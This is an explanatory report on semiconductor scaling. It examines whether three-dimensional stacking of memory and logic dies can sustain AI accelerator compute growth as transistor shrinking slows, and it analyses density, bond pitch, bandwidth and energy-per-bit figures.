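# Whether three-dimensional integration can sustain AI compute growth as transistor scaling slows

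## What has slowed in chipmaking, and what is three-dimensional integration?

Three-dimensional (3D) integration stacks active pieces of silicon on top of one another and connects them with vertical wires that carry data. An ordinary chip has a single layer of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. For half a century, manufacturers improved chips mainly by shrinking these switches. They still do, but each round of shrinking brings less improvement than it used to, while AI companies want more computing power every year. Stacking is one way to address this gap, and most makers of AI accelerators (processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs) already use some form of it. How far stacking can replace shrinking depends on which benefits shrinking provided and on the kind of stacking used.

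### What a shrink used to deliver

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. This forecast, known as Moore's law, covers the number of components but not the power they use. A chip with twice as many transistors, each drawing as much power as before, would give off twice the heat.

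Chips avoided this because of a second regularity, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A switching transistor draws power of roughly P = C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k, the capacitance also falls by k and the transistor can switch k times faster. Its power at that speed is (C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = P/k². Its area also falls by k², so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

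A typical k was about 1.4, which halves the area of each transistor. Each generation fit twice as many transistors on the same piece of silicon and ran them at a 40% faster clock, with the same heat output. The energy of a single switching event (C × V²) fell almost threefold. Each transistor also became cheaper, though that trend has since weakened.

By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer cut the supply voltage in step with transistor size. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. Dennard scaling therefore slowed markedly from about 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. If V stays constant, a shrink at the same clock speed raises the power per square millimetre by a factor of k, and a shrink with the usual faster clock doubles it. Designers mostly stopped raising clock speeds and used the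 extra transistors for more processor cores. Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. Computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years after that. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives a gain of roughly 80-fold and the later rate 14-fold.

This slowdown hurt AI accelerators less than it hurt most chips. Matrix arithmetic splits into thousands of multiplications that can run in parallel, so a designer can use more transistors to do more work without a faster clock. An accelerator mainly needs more transistors, less energy per operation, and data delivered fast enough to keep up with the arithmetic.

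### What a shrink delivers now

Chipmakers sell each generation of their manufacturing technology as a process node, with a name such as "3 nm" or N3. The number has not matched any physical dimension since roughly the 22 and 28 nm generation, and its meaning varies between companies. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* (Martins and Kobylinska) gives the density of the densest 2 nm logic as about 313 million transistors per square millimetre at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading-edge chips, and about 231 million at Samsung.

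Comparing successive nodes from one manufacturer is safer. The table below uses TSMC's stated gains for its own nodes, with whole-chip figures from AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. "Logic" means the circuits that compute. "Mixed chip" means TSMC's standard blend of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, which is closer to a real product than logic alone.

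| Step | Logic density | Mixed-chip density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 3× | – | 55% lower |
| N5 to N3E | about 1.6× | about 1.3× | over 30% lower |
| N3E to N2 (in volume production since late 2025) | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | 25–30% lower |
| N2 to A14 (due in 2028) | over 1.2× | – | up to 30% lower |

The N16-to-N7 row slightly overstates past gains because it spans two steps, with a 10 nm node in between. The average gain per step was about 1.7× the density and a third less power. Density gains have still clearly weakened, from 1.7× to 1.2× for logic and less for a whole chip. Power savings have held up much better, moving from a third to between 25 and 30%. People who disagree about whether scaling is dead are often looking at different columns.

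A designer using N2 can take either the power saving or 10 to 15% more speed at the same power, but not both in full. If a die (one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) stays the same size but holds 15% more transistors, it does 15% more work on 14 to 20% less power at the old clock speed. With the extra speed, it does roughly 27 to 32% more work on about 15% more power. These gains are useful, but N2 arrived about two years after N3E, and at the pace of Moore's law the transistor count alone would have doubled in that time.

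Real products may gain even less. Martins and Kobylinska point out that manufacturers derive these figures from their own test chips and reference circuits, and that a good part of the gain is lost before a design is finished. Wiring is a large part of the reason. As copper wires get thinner, the linings that keep the copper in place take up more of the cross-section, resistance rises disproportionately, and more of each signal's delay comes from the wire instead of the transistor. The projected gains do not recover at later nodes either. TSMC (2026) says that A13, which follows A14 in 2029, will save 6% of area.

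Much of the gap between the logic column and the mixed-chip column comes from memory. Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory that designers build into the processor, usually with six transistors per bit, to keep data near the arithmetic. For decades it shrank along with everything else. Then, at an industry conference in December 2022, TSMC presented the N3E node with an SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) notes that the N5 cell is the same size, although logic became about 1.6 times denser over the same step, on TSMC's own figures. The cell is still 0.021 square micrometres on N2, according to the 2025 paper summarised in TSMC's *Memory*. The company's engineers raised SRAM density to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous node, by improving the design around the cell. The journalist Lammers puts N5 at 32 megabits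 per square millimetre, so SRAM density has risen by about 19% over two full generations.

WikiChip Fuse worked through what this does to a hypothetical chip of ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM:

- On N16 the chip occupies about 255 square millimetres, and SRAM takes up 17.6% of it.
- On N5 it shrinks to 56 square millimetres, with SRAM at 22.5%.
- On N3 it shrinks only to 44, with SRAM at nearly 30%.

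The memory stays at 12.58 square millimetres while the logic around it shrinks. If the newest node stores hardly more data per square millimetre than an older one, designers have little reason to use it for large caches, and some reason to put those caches on a separate die made on an older node and stacked above or below the processor.

### The reticle limit

Designers who cannot fit many more transistors into each square millimetre can still make a chip larger, up to a limit. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern by projecting light from a mask, or reticle, onto the wafer. The standard exposure field is 26 by 33 millimetres (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). This area of 858 square millimetres, called the reticle limit, is the maximum size of a conventional die.

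The next generation of lithography machines will reduce the maximum die size. High-NA lithography prints finer features, but its optics shrink the mask's image twice as much in one direction, so the same mask covers an exposure field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres. A larger die requires stitching two exposures together with great precision. ASML (2026), the Dutch company that builds the machines, has started an initiative with TSMC to move the industry to masks large enough to make stitching unnecessary. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TSMC plans to adopt High-NA in 2030, so chipmakers will have to work with the smaller field for some years after that.

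Accelerator designers have already reached the reticle limit, so they now put several dies in one package, with links fast enough for the package to work as a single processor. For example, NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU consists of two dies built to the reticle limit, with 336 billion transistors in total.

The two most important numbers for describing an accelerator such as Rubin are its arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Rubin's peak is 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations per second, on numbers stored in a compact four-bit format. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from or write to memory per second, and Rubin's peak is 22 terabytes per second. At these peak rates, the chip can do about 2,300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that does fewer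 operations than that on each byte leaves arithmetic units idle, and adding transistors to those units will not speed it up.

Placing dies side by side in a larger package is an alternative to stacking them, and the industry is pursuing both. TSMC now produces packages with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit and plans one with 14 times that area for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. The drawback is that signals travel farther between side-by-side dies. They have to leave one die at its edge and cross the package to the next, whereas a vertical connection can start anywhere on the die's surface and may be only micrometres long.

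### How manufacturers join dies

The joining methods differ mainly in how many connections fit into a square millimetre. Engineers describe this by the bond pitch, the distance from one connection to the next. On a square grid, the number of connections per square millimetre is (1,000 ÷ pitch in micrometres)², so halving the pitch quadruples that number.

**2.5D integration** has the fewest connections between dies. The dies sit side by side on an interposer, a shared slab of wiring usually made of silicon. TSMC sells its version as CoWoS. Small solder joints called microbumps attach each die to the interposer. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, the wiring on a silicon interposer is ten times as dense as the wiring in the package substrate below it, and the processor and its memory are less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. The method is called 2.5D because no active die is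 stacked on another active die.

**Through-silicon vias with microbumps** allow true stacking. A through-silicon via (TSV) is a metal connection that runs vertically through a die. To make one, manufacturers etch a deep hole into the wafer, coat its walls with an insulator and a barrier that keeps copper out of the silicon, and fill it with copper. They then grind down the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed. A microbump on the exposed copper joins the die to its neighbour. A reference via from the Belgian research centre imec is 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep, so manufacturers must grind away more than nine-tenths of a wafer that is initially 775 micrometres thick.

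Microbumps have long had a pitch of around 40 micrometres. Accounts of the latest memory differ. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) describes pitches tightening towards 10 micrometres, while Silicon Almanac gives 30 for the memory SK hynix makes today, based on the company's slides. For stacks of logic dies, AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress* reported a 2024 plan for 25 micrometres in 2025 and 16 in 2027. imec expects solder pitches to stop shrinking somewhere between 10 and 5 micrometres.

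**Hybrid bonding** uses no solder. Manufacturers polish two faces flat, leaving the copper pads less than 2.5 nanometres below the surrounding insulator, then place the faces together and heat them. The insulator on one face bonds to the insulator on the other, and the copper expands until the pads meet and join. Because there is no solder to spread sideways, the pads can sit much closer together. TSMC has reduced the pitch from 9 micrometres to 6, which is in volume production on logic chips, and plans to reach 4.5 by 2029. That is well behind its 2024 roadmap, which aimed for 3 micrometres in 2027.

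Manufacturers can bond two whole wafers and then cut them up, or place individual dies on a wafer one at a time. Bonding whole wafers is faster and allows the finest pitch, because one alignment serves every die. However, both wafers must carry dies of the same size, and a faulty die spoils the good one bonded to it. Placing dies individually lets a manufacturer test them first and mix sizes and process nodes, but production is slower and the pitch is coarser. In the best research results, the French institute CEA-Leti showed a pitch of 1 micrometre for single dies at a conference in May 2026, while imec (2026) and the equipment maker EV Group showed 200 nanometres for whole wafers. The imec result came from a test vehicle, not a product (van Gerven, *Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers*, 2026).

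| Joint | Pitch (µm) | Positions per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbump | 40 | 625 | Long-standing practice |
| Microbump, TSMC logic stacks | 16 | 3,900 | On the 2024 roadmap for 2027 |
| Hybrid bond, TSMC | 6 | 27,800 | In production |
| Hybrid bond, TSMC | 4.5 | 49,400 | Planned for 2029 |
| Hybrid bond, single dies | 1 | 1 million | Research |
| Hybrid bond, whole wafers | 0.2 | 25 million | Research |

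These counts are calculated from geometry alone. The number of useful signals is smaller and also depends on which way the dies face. A die carries its transistors and wiring on one side, its face. In a face-to-back stack, every signal has to cross the silicon of one die through a TSV, and TSVs are bulky enough to displace transistors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap* cites Broadcom, a chip designer, for about 1,500 signals per square millimetre in a real face-to-back design, against about 14,000 for two dies hybrid-bonded face to face. If the 14,000 refers to a 6-micrometre pitch, it is about half the available positions; the others presumably carry power and ground. Once two dies are bonded face to face, a third tier (a tier is one layer of active silicon in a stack) has to connect through the back of one of them.

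In **monolithic 3D**, the manufacturer builds a second layer of transistors on a wafer that already has one, rather than bonding finished dies. The lithography machine aligns the new layer to the old one, as it does for every other layer on a chip, so the vertical connections could in principle be as fine as the chip's ordinary wiring. But the usual methods for making good transistors require temperatures that would damage the wiring already underneath. Monolithic 3D remains a research technique for high-performance logic.

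### Memory on memory, memory on logic, logic on logic

People use "3D" for products that have little in common beyond the vertical wires. It helps to ask what is sitting on what.

Stacking memory on memory is already established. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies on top of a base die that handles the connection to the processor. DRAM is the dense, cheap memory that serves as a computer's main store. The current standard, HBM4, allows up to 16 DRAM dies and 64 gigabytes in a stack. The whole stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall, the thickness of the wafer used for the processor beside it, so each DRAM die is only 30 to 50 micrometres thick. TSVs run through the dies, and microbumps join each die to the next. HBM4 raised the height limit from 720 micrometres, which let memory makers keep using microbumps and put off hybrid bonding until late in the decade.

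HBM is fast mainly because it has many data lines. A DDR5 memory module on a circuit board has 64 data lines and moves 51.2 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each only slightly faster, and moves about 2,000 gigabytes per second, or 40 times as much. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, but an interposer does, which is why HBM sits beside the processor in a 2.5D package. In an accelerator with HBM, the processor and memory stacks therefore sit side by side, and only the memory is three-dimensional.

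Memory on logic puts memory directly above or below the processor. AMD has done this in volume for several years with 3D V-Cache, an extra die of SRAM that it hybrid-bonds to some of its general-purpose processors. Engineers would also like to stack DRAM, which stores far more per square millimetre than SRAM, and let data travel vertically to the arithmetic units instead of out through the edge of the die.

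Logic-on-logic stacking places one computing die on another. It is the closest substitute for a denser node because it is the only one of these arrangements that directly adds transistors for arithmetic. It is also the hardest to cool, since both dies give off a lot of heat. Products so far only partly stack logic on logic. Intel began shipping its Clearwater Forest server processor in the first half of 2026, with compute dies hybrid-bonded to base dies that hold cache and communication circuits. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of its N2-on-N2 stacks. That is about the increase that would come from reducing the spacing between connections from 6 to 4.5 micrometres.

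Nearly all high-end AI accelerators on sale in late 2026 use HBM. AMD's Instinct line also bonds compute dies on top of dies that carry cache and input-output circuits. The mainstream accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD and Google do not yet stack DRAM directly on the processor or one full tier of arithmetic circuits on another.

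## How much of the growth in AI compute has come from better chips?

If stacking is to sustain the growth of AI compute, it has to replace whatever smaller transistors have been contributing. That contribution is easy to overestimate, because AI companies also buy more chips every year, and chip designers put more silicon in each package and use shorter numbers. The accounting starts from an identity:

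total compute = number of chips × performance per chip

The second factor splits again:

performance per chip = transistor density × silicon area × operations per transistor per second

Area is the total for all the logic dies in a package. The last factor depends on the number format, the share of the chip made up of specialised matrix circuits, and the clock speed. Shrinking transistors raises density directly and also lowers the energy per operation, which the identity does not include.

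### More chips or better chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power chip designers sell each quarter. It measures this in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, NVIDIA's 2022 accelerator. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. The estimate covers all chips sold, including any not yet switched on, and assumes they run at the peak rates on their specification sheets. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. NVIDIA had also recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, so any slowdown could be a lull between chip generations.

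Epoch AI also lists unit sales beside computing power, so growth from selling more chips can be separated from growth from better chips. NVIDIA sold about 400,000 data-centre accelerators in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.07 million a year later, or 2.7 times as many. Their combined computing power grew only 2.4-fold, so all of that year's growth came from selling more chips. The average chip was slower because a quarter of the later ones were H20s, a model for the Chinese market with 15% of an H100's speed.

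Growth then came mostly from better chips rather than more of them. Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance per dollar imply that NVIDIA sold about 1.2 million chips in the last quarter of 2025, only 12% more than in the third quarter of 2024. But the chips had 3.6 times the computing power, because the Blackwell generation had replaced the H100. Over the whole period from late 2023 to late 2025, unit sales and average performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year.

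*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiles data on more than 500 systems, finds much the same split. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold, so performance per chip grew a little under 1.6-fold. Better chips therefore supplied about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The share varies a lot from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU accelerators grew 65% in units and 100% in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the average chip improved by about a fifth.

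### What made each chip better

The table lists four generations of NVIDIA accelerators. The transistor counts, die areas and power ratings come from NVIDIA, and the arithmetic rates for the H100 and GB200 come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Rubin is on sale now, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
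|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process family | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| Transistors (billion) | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Logic area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | up to 1,716 | up to 1,716 |
| Density (million per mm²) | 66 | 98 | 121 | 196 |
| 16-bit rate (trillion/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit rate (trillion/s) | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point rate (trillion/s) | – | – | 10,000 | 35,000 |
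| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Power (W) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Two of the Rubin entries differ from figures that NVIDIA advertises. The 50 petaflops given earlier as Rubin's peak is a "sparse" rate, which the chip reaches only when half the values in a calculation are zero and can be skipped. NVIDIA lists 35 petaflops for ordinary, dense arithmetic. The often-quoted fivefold gain over Blackwell compares Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense one; the gain is 3.5-fold when both rates are dense. NVIDIA's preliminary datasheet of June 2026 listed a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, but the product page for the rack it now sells lists 19.2.

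Dividing each generation's figures by the previous generation's separates the sources of the gain. The fourth column, the product of the first three, is the gain with the number format fixed at 16 bits. The fifth shows how much the speed of the chip's fastest format grew relative to its 16-bit speed. The fastest format is taken to be 16 bits on the A100, 8 bits on the H100 and 4 bits on the other two chips.

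| Step | Density | Area | 16-bit operations per transistor | 16-bit rate | Extra gain from low precision | Quickest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.5× | 1.0× | 2.1× | 3.2× | 2.0× | 6.3× |
| H100 to GB200 | 1.2× | 2.1× | 1.0× | 2.5× | 2.0× | 5.1× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.6× | 2.2× | 3.5× |
| A100 to Rubin | 3.0× | 2.1× | 2.1× | 12.8× | 8.8× | 112× |

The gain in operations per transistor came entirely from the first step, to the H100. NVIDIA raised the clock from 1.41 to about 1.83 gigahertz, a factor of 1.3, and doubled the 16-bit work each processor block does per clock cycle. From the H100 to Rubin, the 16-bit rate rose 4.0 times and the transistor count 4.2 times, so 16-bit operations per transistor fell slightly despite any further gains in clock speed or circuit design.

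Most of the improvement in chips went into low-precision arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits per value doubles the rate of computation, so going from 16 bits to 4 should make a chip four times as fast. Rubin's 4-bit rate is 8.8 times its 16-bit rate, which means NVIDIA has also devoted a growing share of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. For example, the GB300, a revised Blackwell that followed the GB200, has a 4-bit rate 50% higher than the GB200's, but the same 8-bit and 16-bit rates.

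That leaves a factor of 3.0 over six years for transistor density, which is 20% a year, or a doubling every 3.8 years. If density had stayed at the A100's level and every other improvement had still happened, the 16-bit rate would have risen 4.3 times instead of 12.8, and the rate in the fastest format 38 times instead of 112. On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for 43% of the first gain and 23% of the second. On the same scale, its 1.2-fold yearly growth is about a fifth of the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power sold.

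These shares are approximate. NVIDIA describes the Blackwell and Rubin dies as limited by the reticle but doesn't give their exact size, so the table assumes the full 858 square millimetres for each. If each die is 800 square millimetres, the density factor becomes 3.2 and the area factor 1.9. Transistor counts also depend on the mix of circuits. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, which matches the density gain TSMC gives for pure logic when moving from N5 to N3E and exceeds the 1.3-fold gain it gives for a mixed chip.

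Some of the other factors will be hard to repeat. Silicon area doubled once, when NVIDIA went from one die to two, and can grow again only with larger packages. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), designers had taken most of the easy gains from shorter number formats by 2025, with little or no room left below 4 bits. Shorter formats had been the largest contributor, and their gains were running out while those from transistor density, a smaller contributor, were also slowing.

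### Bandwidth, money and electricity

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to a chip's value if the memory cannot supply data fast enough or the owner cannot afford the power. To compare the trends fairly, the next table measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, which US export controls call total processing performance. A 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one, so a chip does not score higher merely by using shorter numbers.

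| Measure | Epoch AI's trend | A100 to GB200 | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.6× a year since 2015 | 8.0× | 28× |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | slower than performance | 3.9× | 9.4× |
| Performance per dollar | doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s; every 1.7 years since 2023 | 2.7× | – |
| Performance per watt | doubling every 2.7 years | 2.7× | 6.2× |

Performance per watt and per dollar have improved the least. If a Rubin GPU draws 1,800 watts, as NVIDIA assumes in one comparison, it uses 4.5 times as much power as an A100. On that assumption, 16-bit performance per watt has risen only 2.9-fold in six years, and by just 7% from the GB200 to Rubin.

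Epoch AI's overview gives the long-run gain in energy efficiency as "roughly 40%" a year, but also as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is about 29% a year. In its example, a B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100 four years older, which is closer to the lower rate. Epoch AI's older analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years and raw speed every 2.3 years.

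Performance per dollar has risen in jumps. Epoch AI finds that it grew by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending rose about 1.6-fold after inflation and performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold, so buyers got 2.8 times as much total performance.

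The choice of measure also affects which chip is the best value. Per dollar, the GB300 scores 2.33 times as high as an H100, and the GB200 scores 1.76 times as high. But the GB300 costs more than the GB200 and has the same 8-bit rate, so for 8-bit work it scores only about 1.55 times as high as an H100 per dollar, and the GB200 is the better value.

Prices also reflect bargaining power. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the same scale, largely because Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's margin.

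Chen (2026), in *Breaking AI's memory wall*, gives the usual view that memory bandwidth is growing more slowly than processor performance. This is true per chip, but the size of the gap depends on whether it is measured per byte or per number fetched. In the time it took to fetch one byte, the A100 could do about 150 operations on 16-bit numbers. Rubin can do about 1,800 on 4-bit numbers, a twelvefold increase. But a byte holds two 4-bit numbers and only half of a 16-bit number, so operations per number fetched rose only threefold, from about 310 to 910. Shorter numbers have reduced the load on memory as well as on the arithmetic units, and these gains will end when the numbers stop getting shorter.

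Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips sold has grown 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year, while their total 8-bit computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The comparison is rough, but bandwidth may have grown faster because designers can upgrade the memory without changing the processor. NVIDIA did this with the H200, which has the same arithmetic rates as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth.

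Upgrades like these are one reason peak arithmetic can understate progress. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Both figures count all the chips sold to date, unlike the nine-month doubling, which refers to each quarter's new sales.

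A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, illustrates how large such gaps can get. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents and finds how many a system can serve at once while meeting targets for response time and output speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4. That is 41 times as many, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit rate and 1.7 times the bandwidth. The GB300 can also use 4-bit numbers and has twice the memory, and NVIDIA links it in fast groups of 72 chips rather than eight. The speed targets probably exaggerate the difference, since a system that barely meets them can serve very few agents at once. Even so, a forecast based on FLOP/s alone would have missed most of this improvement.

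### Three meanings of "sustain"

Growth per chip is the easiest to sustain by stacking. The benchmark is 1.6-fold growth a year, less than half of which has come from transistor density. At the pace from the A100 to Rubin, adding a second full tier of equally dense logic would match nearly four years of density gains. To keep substituting stacking for smaller transistors, designers would have to double the number of tiers about every four years, from one to two, then four, then eight, and find ways to power and cool them all.

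The amount of compute a fixed budget can buy grows only as fast as compute per dollar. A stack with twice the transistors at twice the price doesn't improve that figure unless it saves money elsewhere in the server or keeps its arithmetic units busier. Compute per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, but much of that growth came from a single product transition. The longer-run rate of about 32% a year, which doubles compute per dollar every 2.5 years, is a safer benchmark.

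Growth in compute **per watt** matters most to a company whose data centre has a fixed electricity supply, and it depends most heavily on shrinking transistors. Two full node steps, each cutting power by about 30%, would roughly double compute per watt (1 ÷ 0.7²), which is most of the 2.9-fold improvement at 16 bits since the A100. Stacking can save power only on moving data, not on switching transistors, so its value by this measure depends on how much of an accelerator's energy goes into moving data rather than computing.

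## Why does stacking memory on a processor raise bandwidth and save energy?

An accelerator takes time and energy to fetch numbers as well as to multiply them. Stacking memory on the processor can reduce the time and energy needed for fetching, because the face of a die has room for far more connections than its edge, and the connections can be much shorter.

### Edge and face

A memory's bandwidth is a simple product:

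bandwidth = number of data connections × data rate per connection

HBM sits beside the processor, so all of its data has to cross the processor's edge. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts the edge available for memory on a single full-size die at 33 millimetres at most. Memory on top of the die can connect anywhere on its face. Doubling a die's length and width doubles its edge but quadruples the area of its face.

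An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each carrying up to 8 gigabits per second, according to the announcement on Business Wire. Together they carry up to 16,384 gigabits per second, or about 2 terabytes per second. Manufacturers get more bandwidth by running the connections faster. Rubin's eight stacks deliver 19.2 terabytes per second in total, or about 9.4 gigabits per second for each connection. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes a Samsung stack that reaches 13 gigabits per second per connection and 3.3 terabytes per second in total.

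Most of HBM's bandwidth growth has come from faster connections. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compiles figures showing that bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold between the first HBM in 2013 and HBM4 in 2026. The number of connections only doubled, while the speed of each connection rose eightfold.

DRAM on the face of a processor can use many slow connections instead. Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm2 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding*, built such a chip at Alibaba and the Chinese memory designer UniIC. They hybrid-bonded a DRAM die to a logic die of the same size, 602 square millimetres. The DRAM has 36 blocks, each block has eight banks (sections that can work independently), and each bank has 128 data connections:

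36 × 8 × 128 = 36,864 connections

36,864 × 0.3 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,382 GB/s, or about 1.4 TB/s

The chip has 18 times as many data connections as an HBM4 stack and runs each at about 1/27 of the speed, which gives it two-thirds of the stack's bandwidth. It does this with 25 nm DRAM and 55 nm logic, both many generations old.

The chip also uses very few of its possible connections for data. Its bond pitch is 3 micrometres, which Niu and colleagues say allows up to 110,000 connections per square millimetre. It has 61 data connections per square millimetre, about one for every 1,800 possible positions. Power, ground and commands need some of the other positions, but the wiring could still carry far more data than this DRAM can supply. At Broadcom's practical figure of 14,000 signals per square millimetre, a full-size die would have room for 12 million signals. Even at 0.3 gigabits per second each,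 they could carry 450 terabytes per second in total.

Stacking memory on a processor may not require hybrid bonding. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, the start-up d-Matrix presented Raptor, an accelerator with a logic die on top of a DRAM die. The connections between the dies are 36 micrometres apart, close to the usual microbump pitch. According to company figures in ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Raptor reaches about 100 terabytes per second, with roughly 20 times the bandwidth per square millimetre of silicon of accelerators with HBM4. ServeTheHome's reporter had not seen it running.

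These face-wide totals assume that each part of the processor reads mostly from the memory directly above or below it. If data has to travel sideways to another part of the die, the processor's internal network becomes the bottleneck. In a simulated design by Long and colleagues, spreading data evenly over the memory would send 22.6 terabytes per second through the middle of the die, more than the 16.9 its network can carry. Placing each core's data above that core cuts this traffic to less than 0.2 terabytes per second, but requires software to manage the placement.

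### Why a shorter wire needs less energy

To send a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire. The energy this takes is proportional to C × V², as it is for a transistor. C is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length, and V is the voltage, so a longer wire uses more energy per bit at the same voltage. Engineers measure energy per bit in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

*RPU* (2026), a proposal for a processor that runs reasoning models, breaks down the energy of reading one bit from HBM:

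- Opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 picojoules when the program reads data in long runs.
- Moving the bit across a die takes 0.2 for every millimetre.
- Each layer that the bit passes through on its way down the stack adds 0.148.
- The interface to the processor takes 0.25.

HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, uses about 3.44 picojoules per bit in total. Opening the row and crossing the interface account for only 0.43 picojoules, so about 3 go into moving the bit within the memory stack. A path of eight layers and nine millimetres would use that much. Placing a connection right next to the bank removes most of this path.

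A slow connection can also use simpler circuits. At 8 gigabits per second or more, each end of the link needs a circuit called a PHY to pack bits into a fast stream, keep the timing aligned and recover the bits on arrival. *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure Based on Wafer-Level Hybrid Bonding* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares HBM3, which has a PHY, with the paper's own bonded DRAM, which runs at 0.27 gigabits per second per connection and has none.

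Lowering HBM's voltage can also save energy, but probably not much. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models reads from HBM4 at several permitted voltages and finds that they use 3.7 to 9.5% less energy per bit than reads from HBM3E at the same data rate. Running HBM4 at its full 8 gigabits per second per pin cancels some or all of that saving.

Designers can save some of the energy without stacking memory on the processor. *RPU* proposes a much smaller HBM stack, still beside the processor, that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit because data travels a shorter distance inside it. This stack would cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte and offer no more bandwidth per millimetre of edge, so a designer who wants several times the bandwidth still has to move the memory connections away from the edge.

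### What the published energy figures measure

Papers on stacked memory often put the energy use of hybrid-bonded DRAM at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) use this range in *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* and say it is 77 to 83% below HBM. Both figures come from fabricated chips in UniIC's line of research. The 0.66 appears in the title of a 2023 conference paper on a chip with several DRAM layers. The 0.88 appears in the title of a 2020 paper by Bai Fujun and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues report the same value for the Alibaba chip.

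Each DRAM block in the Alibaba chip draws 300 milliwatts and delivers 38.4 gigabytes per second, which works out to 0.98 picojoules per bit. This is close to the 0.88 figure, which suggests that 0.88 includes the DRAM's own energy use as well as the link's. However, *M3D-FLOW* (2026) lists 0.3 to 0.88 picojoules per bit as the energy of the connection alone.

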